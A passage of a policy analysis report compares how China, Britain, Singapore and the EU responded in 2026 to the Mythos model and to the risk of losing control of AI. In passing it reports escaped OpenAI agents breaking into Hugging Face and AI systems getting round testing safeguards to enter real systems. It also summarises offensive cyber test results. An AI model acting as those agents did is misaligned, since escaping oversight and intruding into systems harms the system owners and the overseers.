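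Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website published a calmer article. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Qiushi, 2026) repeated Xi's July points and called for red lines, but proposed that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. It also said countries should not stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above everyone else's, presumably a reference to American chip controls.

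### How China scores on the signs

China differs from the United States on the same checklist. The American administration restricted its own companies, but its president said little about danger. In China, the biggest change was in what the leader said.

| Sign | End of 2025 | By 5 December 2026 | Evidence of a moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words | The premier and vice premier called for human control and warned about reckless competition | Xi publicly named loss of control and asked for laws and monitoring | Fairly strong |
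| Money and staff | CnAISDA, with little capacity of its own | No sign of a new safety body with its own experts and access to Xi | Weak |
| Binding rules | Rules for AI applications, but only guidance on extreme risks | Guidelines on agents, compulsory registration of exports, draft export controls | Moderate at most |
| Costs accepted | No clear case | A blocked foreign sale, apparently to keep technology in China | Weak |
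| Offers to rivals | Calls for a framework under the UN | Agreement to hold talks, with no public offer of limits or inspections | Weak |

Xi's words fall just short of the strong version of the first sign, because he named loss of control without describing a catastrophe. But he repeated the warning at home and connected it to new measures. His statements also matter more than an American president's, because ministries and companies study his speeches for instructions. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, expected the July speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

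The binding rules are harder to assess. Registration is compulsory and took effect immediately. But there is no public evidence that officials have used it to stop a release, and the power covers exports, not the training or domestic use of a dangerous model.

Chinese companies became more cautious in some ways. Concordia AI recorded the staged release of GLM-5.3 by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), new limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. A staged release slows a company down in a competitive market. If officials had quietly asked for them, these steps would count as accepted costs, as OpenAI's delay did in the United States. The companies could equally have acted to protect their reputations. Trivium China discussed reports in July that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, so officials were at least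 talking to the companies about how they released models.

### Five explanations for the change

Chinese leaders became more outspoken about AI in the months after Mythos, but the timing alone doesn't establish that Mythos was the reason. At least five explanations are plausible, and they imply different timing, language and policy.

If Mythos alarmed Chinese leaders much as it alarmed American ones, official concern should have jumped soon after April and focused on cyberattacks. The technologists' reactions fit this pattern well, and so does Chen's essay, although it came five months later. The October controls on malicious code and vulnerability research also fit. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year, so Mythos may have influenced it, but the work may also have begun before April. Mythos does less to explain the language about loss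 of control, which had been moving towards the wording of Xi's July speech since at least 2024.

**Learning from American caution.** If Chinese officials learned as Guest expected, they would have become more worried after Washington restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June. They had access to American warnings. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report about Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity. A Chinese news site carried the report two days after the American original.

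But Chinese readers had reasons to see self-interest in American caution. The June order cut off foreigners in particular, and Project Glasswing had already left Chinese companies out. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely. Liu concluded that frontier AI should be cheap and open to everyone. He also felt trapped in an arms race, since other companies would carry on if he stopped. A warning from Anthropic was unlikely to persuade him to slow down.

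Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand. By Chan's account, they did not always believe that climate change was real and serious, but now do. If AI follows the same course, American caution may matter less than evidence Chinese officials gather themselves.

**Chinese models nearing the frontier.** Lu argues that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while their own models lagged behind, and became more interested as the gap closed. Kimi K3 is the obvious example of a Chinese model near the frontier. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is another, because it scored higher than the June version of Mythos on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026). A government cannot dismiss a dangerous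 model as another country's responsibility when the model is domestic and any criminal can download it.

If this explanation is right, officials should have paid attention to China's own strongest models. The October draft fits, because it sets thresholds for size and world ranking that only leading models would reach. The timing also fits, because Kimi K3 came out the day before Xi spoke. He must have prepared his speech earlier, but officials had probably known for some time that such models were coming. The main difficulty is that the 2024 framework described loss of control when Chinese models were further behind. Experts had evidently put the idea into official documents by then, but better Chinese models may explain why Xi took it up two years later.

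Chinese officials might fear Mythos as they would a new American cyberweapon. If so, they would want stronger defences and equally good Chinese models, and would have little interest in slowing down. Chen's essay, the rejection of a slowdown in the same week, and IDC's complaint about Project Glasswing all fit this explanation.

This explanation even fits the continued support for open models, which otherwise seems reckless. After escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the platform analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because more restricted American models had been less useful. Chinese officials could conclude that open models help defenders who have no access to Mythos. But the explanation can't account for *Qiushi*'s warning about an AI with goals of its own, since that danger would not depend on which country had built the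 system.

American officials drew similar conclusions from their own fear of cyberattacks. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor quoted in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), saw more similarities than differences between the two countries on AI safety. But the similarity may divide them when each government fears the other's models.

**A bid for global leadership.** China's leaders may talk about safety because a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to sound responsible. Lu considers this possible and leaves open whether the shift in July was strategic or opportunistic. The setting supports the idea, since Xi spoke to an international audience and China launched the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization around the same time. Schaefer sees the organisation as a way to attract developing countries to Chinese AI. The October draft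 would also make some exports between the organisation's members easier.

Officials probably have motives other than leadership abroad, however, because that alone would give them little reason to raise the danger at home. Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo session before he did so at an international conference, and Chen's essay was about threats to China. The guidelines on agents also put duties on Chinese developers that would impress few foreign governments.

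The third and fourth explanations together account for the most evidence. Stronger Chinese models explain why Xi and the regulators paid more attention to loss of control, and fear of American cyber power explains why the security ministry singled out Mythos. The wish to lead probably influenced where and how Xi spoke. The idea that Chinese officials learned from American caution has the least support, although they may have learned something in private talks that they would not admit in public.

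Only some of this counts as spread. Fear of American cyber power set off by Mythos counts if it makes a Chinese risk-awareness moment more likely, because Mythos also led to the American one. Concern that grew with Chinese models would have arisen even if policy elites in Washington had stayed calm. Lu's account therefore supports the view that policy elites in both countries will become worried as AI improves, but it gives campaigners in Washington little reason to think they can alarm those in Beijing.

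### Whether China had a risk-awareness moment

The specialists in the DigiChina forum agreed that Xi's speech was important but disagreed about what it meant. Arcesati doubted that it showed concern about AI pursuing unintended goals, which is how the international safety community understands the risk. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's theory journal the day before the speech had used it to mean preserving human judgement and power. Lu was more willing to see a real but subtle change of attitude. Schaefer expected tighter regulation but thought Beijing would still put development and stability first.

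Events since July mostly support Schaefer's view. Regulation tightened somewhat and developers kept releasing open models, but the strict limits on releases that Schaefer predicted had not appeared by early December. *Qiushi*'s November warning counts against Arcesati's doubt, because it described an AI whose goals diverge from human expectations. Arcesati also asked whether the talk of export controls came from safety concerns or from fear of leaking technology. Fear of leaks explains most of the October draft, but concern about misuse probably explains the items on malicious code and vulnerabilities.

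On the public evidence, China had probably not had a risk-awareness moment about loss of control by 5 December 2026. Xi had named the danger, but none of the last three signs was strong, and the government was still encouraging companies to publish their most capable models. There is stronger evidence of a moment about AI-enabled cyberattacks, because a senior minister described a serious threat to infrastructure and two ministries drafted relevant controls. But China had still not taken an extreme measure. It has restricted technology exports for years, so the October draft was not unthinkable beforehand, and the draft's exemptions meant it was not very burdensome.

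Chinese leaders may be more frightened than these signs suggest, since an order to a laboratory might never become public. A risk-awareness moment about cyberattacks could have happened inside the security ministry without leaving much trace, so it is reasonable to list that case as "unknown". This is less reasonable for loss of control, because leaders who feared that they might soon be unable to stop an AI system would have had reason to restrict open releases, and outsiders would have noticed such restrictions.

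Guest's forecast is still open, since the year ends on 7 April 2027 if counted from the announcement of Mythos, or in June 2027 if counted from the Commerce Department's order. If Beijing refused before then to let a leading company publish a model because it was too dangerous, that would be much better evidence of a Chinese moment than another speech. Beijing's stated reasons, and whether the model stayed in use in China, would help show whether it feared the model itself or only foreigners having it.

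## How language, beliefs about AI and bureaucracy shape each country's response

In 2026 American officials restricted their own companies while saying little about loss of control, whereas Chinese leaders said more about loss of control but restricted their companies less. Guest had allowed for "cultural or bureaucratic factors" in such differences but didn't say which ones mattered. The most likely are language, beliefs about where AI is heading, suspicion of the other side, and how each government divides up work on AI.

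### One word for safety and security

English-speaking AI specialists usually distinguish safety (protecting people from harm that AI might cause) from security (protecting AI systems from attackers and thieves). Mandarin has one word, *ānquán*, for both. Sheehan (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that Chinese policy documents switch between the two translations without much logic. The official English version of Xi's July speech translates *ānquán* as "security" in one sentence and "safety and security" in another.

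Chinese regulators also use the word to mean keeping politically unwelcome material out of AI output. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mostly about "content risks", though foreign readers might have taken Xi's call for "emergency response systems" to mean shutting down a runaway model. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the official Chinese view of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

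The word "controllable" (*kěkòng*) is just as ambiguous. According to Sheehan, officials in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of state control over the technology behind AI. Explicit concern about humans losing control appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also use the word when discussing industrial machinery. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Forum*, says the word also covers cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An official who promises "secure and controllable" AI may therefore mean that hackers can't get into it, that the party can censor it, that it doesn't depend on American suppliers, or that people can switch it off.

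Outsiders hoping for a Chinese risk-awareness moment may mistake a censorship rule for evidence of one, and those who have seen that mistake too often may dismiss a sincere warning.

However, Chinese officials can be clear when they want to be. Sheehan regards "always under human control" as the standard, explicit phrase for humanity's control over AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 has *ānquán* in its title but specifically discusses terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience was domestic, partly because regulators released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. English terms change too. In 2025, Washington dropped "safety" from the name of its testing institute for political reasons.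 Negotiators can resolve most of these problems by defining their terms, so language probably delays understanding more than it prevents it.

### One race or several

Many people in American AI policy expect a single race to AGI, in which the winner gains a lasting advantage. Chinese policy puts more weight on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and other parts of the economy. "The Chinese believe there is no single race, but multiple races," Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). *MAD problem* (2026), an article on AI diplomacy, reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon".

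These beliefs affect how officials interpret an alarming event. If they expect one race, they take a model like Mythos as a sign that it is nearly over, which gives them reasons both to be afraid and to hurry. Officials who expect several races may see the same model as a problem for banks and software companies and respond with rules for those industries.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the difference is real. He told the newspaper that Chinese leaders "are not as AGI-pilled as the United States is", meaning that they are less convinced that AGI is close and will change everything. They therefore found American talk of loss of control "a bit abstract". In the same article, Sheehan says people in Washington find this hard to believe, and some wonder whether China's emphasis on applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Sheehan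 also points out that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market were valued at about $20 billion.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks China did not choose to fall behind. Its technologists follow American AI closely, and the heads of its top laboratories have publicly complained about their shortage of computing power. Beijing could also gain from seeming uninterested. The newspaper describes a pattern in which China presented itself as the weaker party and won concessions that Washington later regretted, including in talks on joining the World Trade Organization.

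Documents and companies' statements give each account some support. China's five-year plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", but it also promotes models for particular industries. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing is combining the two aims, and cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. ChinaTalk also staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing towards AGI. Its verdict, reproduced in *Comprehensive up-to-date resources*, favoured the sceptic, because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

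What Chinese laboratories do as they catch up is better evidence of whether China wants AGI than its low spending is, because a country that wanted AGI but couldn't afford it would also spend little. Zhipu's wish for a "fully self-training" model suggests that Remler is right about the companies. Sullivan seems right about China's leaders in 2024, but his account fits less well after *Qiushi*'s November warning about an intelligence explosion.

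American beliefs have changed too. The Wire China reports that wanting to lead in AGI helped motivate Biden's chip controls, whereas the Trump administration at first seemed more sceptical of AGI and cared more about keeping American technology dominant worldwide. Both administrations still talked about a race with China, so officials can think in terms of a race without believing in AGI.

Doubts about AGI probably make a Chinese risk-awareness moment about loss of control less likely. But they could also make an agreement like CHARTS easier for China to accept, because a government that doesn't expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage gives up less by promising not to pursue it.

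### Why limits look like traps

Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally" view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". One explanation is that foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the nineteenth century. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist quoted in *MAD problem*, says this history has made officials wary of deals that could slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

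Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial US–China talks, reports that some Chinese observers think the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and imposes restrictions when its lead is large. Some Chinese experts also fear that joint safety tests would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They would probably refuse any inspection of a model's inner workings, but promises would be hard to verify without it. Others doubt that an American commitment would survive Congress or the next election. China might accept real limits, and a new administration might then use the same arrangements to accuse it of cheating.

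Americans are suspicious too. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, suggests in *MAD problem* that Chinese leaders express concern about AI safety only "to make the Americans look bad". American diplomats also remember that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the distrust grew during 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

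Chinese officials noticed the danger of Mythos despite their suspicion. State media were sceptical at first but then described the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". Suspicion seems mainly to affect which remedies officials will accept, because a Chinese minister can fear the model and still refuse an American plan to limit such models.

Even the refusal isn't automatic, since some of China's biggest laboratories use open-source code from Anthropic that governs how AI agents communicate. The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua have also continued through hostile periods, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

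### Who hears the alarm and who can act

A government learns of an alarming event through particular offices, and the duties of those offices influence its response. Reports of AI threats may reach China's top leaders fastest through the Cyberspace Administration of China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that this regulator sits under a party commission where Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a position. The regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, which helps explain why so many Chinese rules on AI safety concern content. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees technology and economic planning, so he probably hears more about AI's promise.

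The diplomats who meet Americans have less influence. The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other ministries. The commerce ministry has more power through export controls, but the state planning commission can overrule it in sensitive cases.

Sheehan observes that people throughout the Chinese system quote Xi to win regulatory fights and research grants. Because Xi's phrases are broad, rivals can quote the same one for different purposes. After the July speech, a laboratory could cite "loss of control" to get money for research on runaway models, while an industrial agency could cite it to get money for safer factory robots. The rivalry extends to conferences. The Cyberspace Administration runs one on the internet and the city of Shanghai runs the one on AI, and Sheehan believes this affects how ministries take part.

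In the United States, elections can replace the people in charge every four years, and lobbying can change a policy within days. In May 2026, for example, after companies objected to the idea of government reviews of new models, the White House sent its industry allies a memo promising that reviews would be voluntary.

Xiao identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who understand frontier models best work at companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while officials have the power to set policy and manage crises. Asia Society finds a similar gap inside each government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing models than any other part of the US government, but it can't stop a model's release. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and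 in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. China's nearest counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network of existing institutions rather than a government agency.

This division of work probably influenced how both governments responded to Mythos. A model that finds software flaws is an obvious concern for the NSA and China's Ministry of State Security, and both agencies already had staff, budgets and a reason to speak up. No agency in either country is clearly responsible for a model that resists its developers. An incident involving such a model might cause more arguments over who should handle it and slow the response, even if it was more frightening.

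Divided governments can still act quickly when their leaders want to and already have the power to do so, as the Commerce Department showed in June. In China, the standards committee TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards just four months after the first version of its safety framework. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

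### The Geneva talks of May 2024

All these factors were present when American and Chinese officials met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 for their first official talks on AI. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the talks lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology and security, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised discussion of AI risks.

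Each government then published its own account. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, China called for the United Nations to lead AI governance and objected sternly to American "restrictions and pressure". The two sides did not issue a joint statement or agree on any project.

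Four people who attended described a more difficult meeting to the Los Angeles Times. They said the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. *MAD problem* reports that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until the United States lifted its chip controls. That seems too strong, because both official accounts record an exchange of views on AI risk. But official accounts of such meetings are usually polite, and unnamed participants may want to blame the other side. The Chinese delegation probably presented its general position but would not discuss loss of control in detail while the chip controls remained.

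Another complaint is that China sent the wrong people. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. But according to the White House's own list, China's technical ministries also sent officials, though these officials may have known little about frontier models. Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked the necessary technical expertise.

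The meeting was also less of a failure by each government's own standards. Beforehand, an American official told The Washington Post that the focus was "how both sides define risk and safety here". Tong Zhao told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China joined such discussions to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. China could achieve all of this without agreeing to anything.

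Better definitions and more scientists would have improved the conversation but not settled the dispute over chips. China wanted the controls lifted, and the United States would not trade chips for promises about safety. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons that November required no such trade. Conflicting interests therefore explain the stalemate better than language or the choice of delegates. Sullivan gives another reason, that Xi and his foreign minister accepted the need to cooperate but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

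During the presidential transition, Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it didn't seem particularly interested.

### Whether culture explains anything more

Some writers trace these differences to national attitudes. The Lowy Institute contrasts a Western habit of treating AI as a source of risk with the approach in China's founding AI strategy. Its examples of the Western habit include the AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022.

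Culture changes slowly, so the differences it produces should last for decades and survive a change of government. But Washington went from the AI Bill of Rights in 2022 to its retreat from AI safety in 2025, and then to the restrictions of June 2026. American culture can't have changed direction twice in that time, but the people in office and the abilities of AI models did change. Chinese official language also changed within a few years, and Xiaomeng Lu's explanation, that Chinese models were catching up, doesn't require any change in Chinese culture.

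Comparison with other countries also weakens the cultural explanation. India and China both demanded money before they would join the ozone treaty. They had similar economic interests, even though their cultures are very different. They also shared a memory of mistreatment by foreign powers, so the case doesn't rule out history as a cause.

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, criticise the idea of a "clash of civilisations" over AI because it extrapolates from present-day politics. They look instead at older influences on each country's philosophy of technology. These influences might explain lasting preferences, but they can't explain why officials become alarmed in a particular year. Institutions are more useful for explaining the timing. Karman Lucero, in Project Syndicate, attributes the lukewarm statements after Geneva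 to the two countries' different domestic approaches to governing AI.

History probably matters most for the form of an agreement. Any country behind in AI has reason to distrust limits proposed by the leading country, but China's memory of unequal treaties may make it especially sensitive to status. In his July speech Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI", which Sheehan connects to what China calls its century of humiliation. Guest thought Chinese elites might have fewer concerns about prestige if the United States and its allies first settled their position informally instead of signing a treaty of their own. One test would be to offer China the same limits in an American draft and in a UN draft. If it accepted only the UN version, status might be the reason, although China also has a practical interest in strengthening a body where it has many supporters.

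Explanations that treat each country as a whole also leave out disagreements within it. Xue Lan and Yi Zeng went to the US Capitol in April 2026 and called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI, while Gao Wen opposes restrictions that would hold AI back. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue, Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying as "policy entrepreneurs" who worked for years to get AI safety taken seriously in Beijing.

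Americans are at least as divided. While Dario Amodei was calling for limits on China's access to chips, about 80 percent of the companies backed by the American investor Andreessen Horowitz reportedly used open Chinese models, according to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026). Those companies may be closer to Moonshot than to Anthropic on whether to restrict such models. A forecast of how "China" or "the United States" will react to the next alarming event therefore has to account for which officials will hear about it first, what they want, and whether they can reach the leader.

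## How Britain, Singapore and the European Union responded

American and Chinese officials watched the events of 2026 as rivals, so it is hard to separate their fear of AI from their fear of each other. Singapore, Britain and the European Union saw the same events but were not competing for the lead in AI. In April, all three responded to Mythos mainly as a threat to computer security. In the autumn, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems, their leaders warned that AI must stay under human control.

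### Singapore

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The agency warned that frontier models can cut the time hackers need to write an attack from months to hours, and urged companies to patch serious flaws immediately, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the advisory was not binding. A spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *Cybersecurity alert in S'pore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model* was fairly calm, and said that such tools mostly automate and speed up known methods of attack.

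On 5 May the agency wrote to the boards and senior leaders of every operator of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as power and banking. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament (MDDI, 2026) that the letter set out expectations including "a review of cyber risk posture in light of AI-enabled threats". The ministry wanted directors and chief executives to take charge rather than leave the matter to their IT teams. It told organisations to identify their systems, patch them faster, monitor them continuously, control their own use of AI, and use AI for defence. Oh (2026) reports in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* that the country's financial regulator had also met the heads of major financial institutions, much as Bessent and Powell had done in Washington.

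The ministry told Parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and could not test it. It relied on published evaluations, intelligence about attackers and its contacts with AI companies. It concluded that Mythos was part of "a continuum rather than a step change", because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and open models would probably catch up within months. It thought AI-enabled attacks amplified a risk the financial system already faced. That assessment is less dramatic than the American one but not complacent, because if several models can do what Mythos does, restricting one won't protect anyone for long and better defences are the sensible response.

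By September, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was concerned about more than cyberattacks. He joined other leaders in signing a statement organised by Finland and Norway, and wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026). The statement, published on 21 September in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

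Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, called the proposed institution an excellent first step. But he also wanted governments to press companies to immediately limit the use of AI to improve itself (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*). His group has an interest in asking for more, but he is right that the leaders made no binding commitments and imposed none on others.

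Singapore's response was quick and practical, but it doesn't meet the definition of a risk-awareness moment. The government asked infrastructure operators to do more of what they should already have been doing. It had the legal power to give those operators orders and was reviewing their obligations, but it put no limits on AI developers. A country without a frontier developer has fewer extreme measures available, although it could still, for example, ban certain models in banks or hospitals. There is no public sign that ministers came close to doing that.

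### Britain

Britain could test Mythos itself through its AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023 that had been measuring the cyber abilities of AI models for three years. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published in April, called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving fast. Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level exercises in breaking into systems. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-guarded one.

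A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over the first simulated network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These results did not immediately make British ministers talk about losing control. In late April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, gave a speech on AI and national security. She said that the abilities of AI models were doubling every four months and that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power (Kendall, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Her main answer was more British leverage. She wanted to back more British technology companies and develop a national plan for AI hardware (Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater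 control and leverage over AI*, 2026). Shortly before he became prime minister in July, Andy Burnham set out his plans for the country without mentioning AI (Whittle, *Manchesterism is the missing piece of a national AI policy*, 2026).

On 4 September, prompted by the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face that summer, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By 22 September, Burnham planned to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

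On 29 November the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI. Their letter became public the next day at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, because companies were increasingly using their models to build the next ones. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems. Both quotations are from The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

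Burnham repeated the warning on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. He said the world was at a "tipping point" and that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year (ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, but accepted that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

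The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four guardrails he has in mind:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

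These are aims for a negotiation. The announcement set no threshold at which a company would have to stop training a model. Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. He had an immediate reason, because an attack had just forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the attackers had probably used AI tools, and told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

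Of the three governments, Britain's came closest to a risk-awareness moment. Burnham warned Parliament about loss of control and linked the warning to a new committee with direct access to him. The £500 million falls within the range of costs that Guest considered very burdensome, but a government can spend that much on computer security without doing anything unthinkable, and the money covers ordinary cyberattacks as well as AI that escapes control. Britain had not stopped or delayed a model, or offered to limit its own companies in return for limits elsewhere. By 5 December, it had not met the working rule for a risk-awareness moment, which requires strong evidence of binding rules, costs or offers. However, Burnham's statement was less than a week old, and he may still follow it with more burdensome measures.

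### The European Union

EU officials also reacted within eight days. They met Anthropic on 15 April to discuss Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. But they spent most of the next three months trying to get access to the model.

In May Mythos was still unavailable to EU institutions, although OpenAI had shared its own cyber model with them. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that attackers might turn software flaws into weapons and that selective access might weaken Europe's control over its own technology. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model in person (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Days later, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA,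 the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides were still negotiating the terms of secure access when Agence Europe published *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

The American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models on 12 June. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

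Many Europeans took the American order as a lesson about their dependence on the United States. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the withdrawal as a "kill switch" in *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* and asked for more European digital autonomy. When a European Parliament committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July, members discussed Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, but much of the hearing was about sovereignty, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. This reaction was reasonable, since the order cut off foreigners in particular, but it meant that a costly act of American caution gave Europeans a reason to build their own powerful models.

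Unlike Britain and Singapore, the EU has a law written for the most capable general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office, which supervises such models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). But the EU had adopted that law, the AI Act, in 2024, and the enforcement date was already fixed, so the powers aren't evidence that Mythos alarmed anyone. Mythos did give the Commission a specific reason to use them, and its officials now thought regulators should expect access to unreleased models. If the AI Office used the law to keep a leading model off the European market because of a catastrophic risk, that would be strong evidence of a risk-awareness moment.

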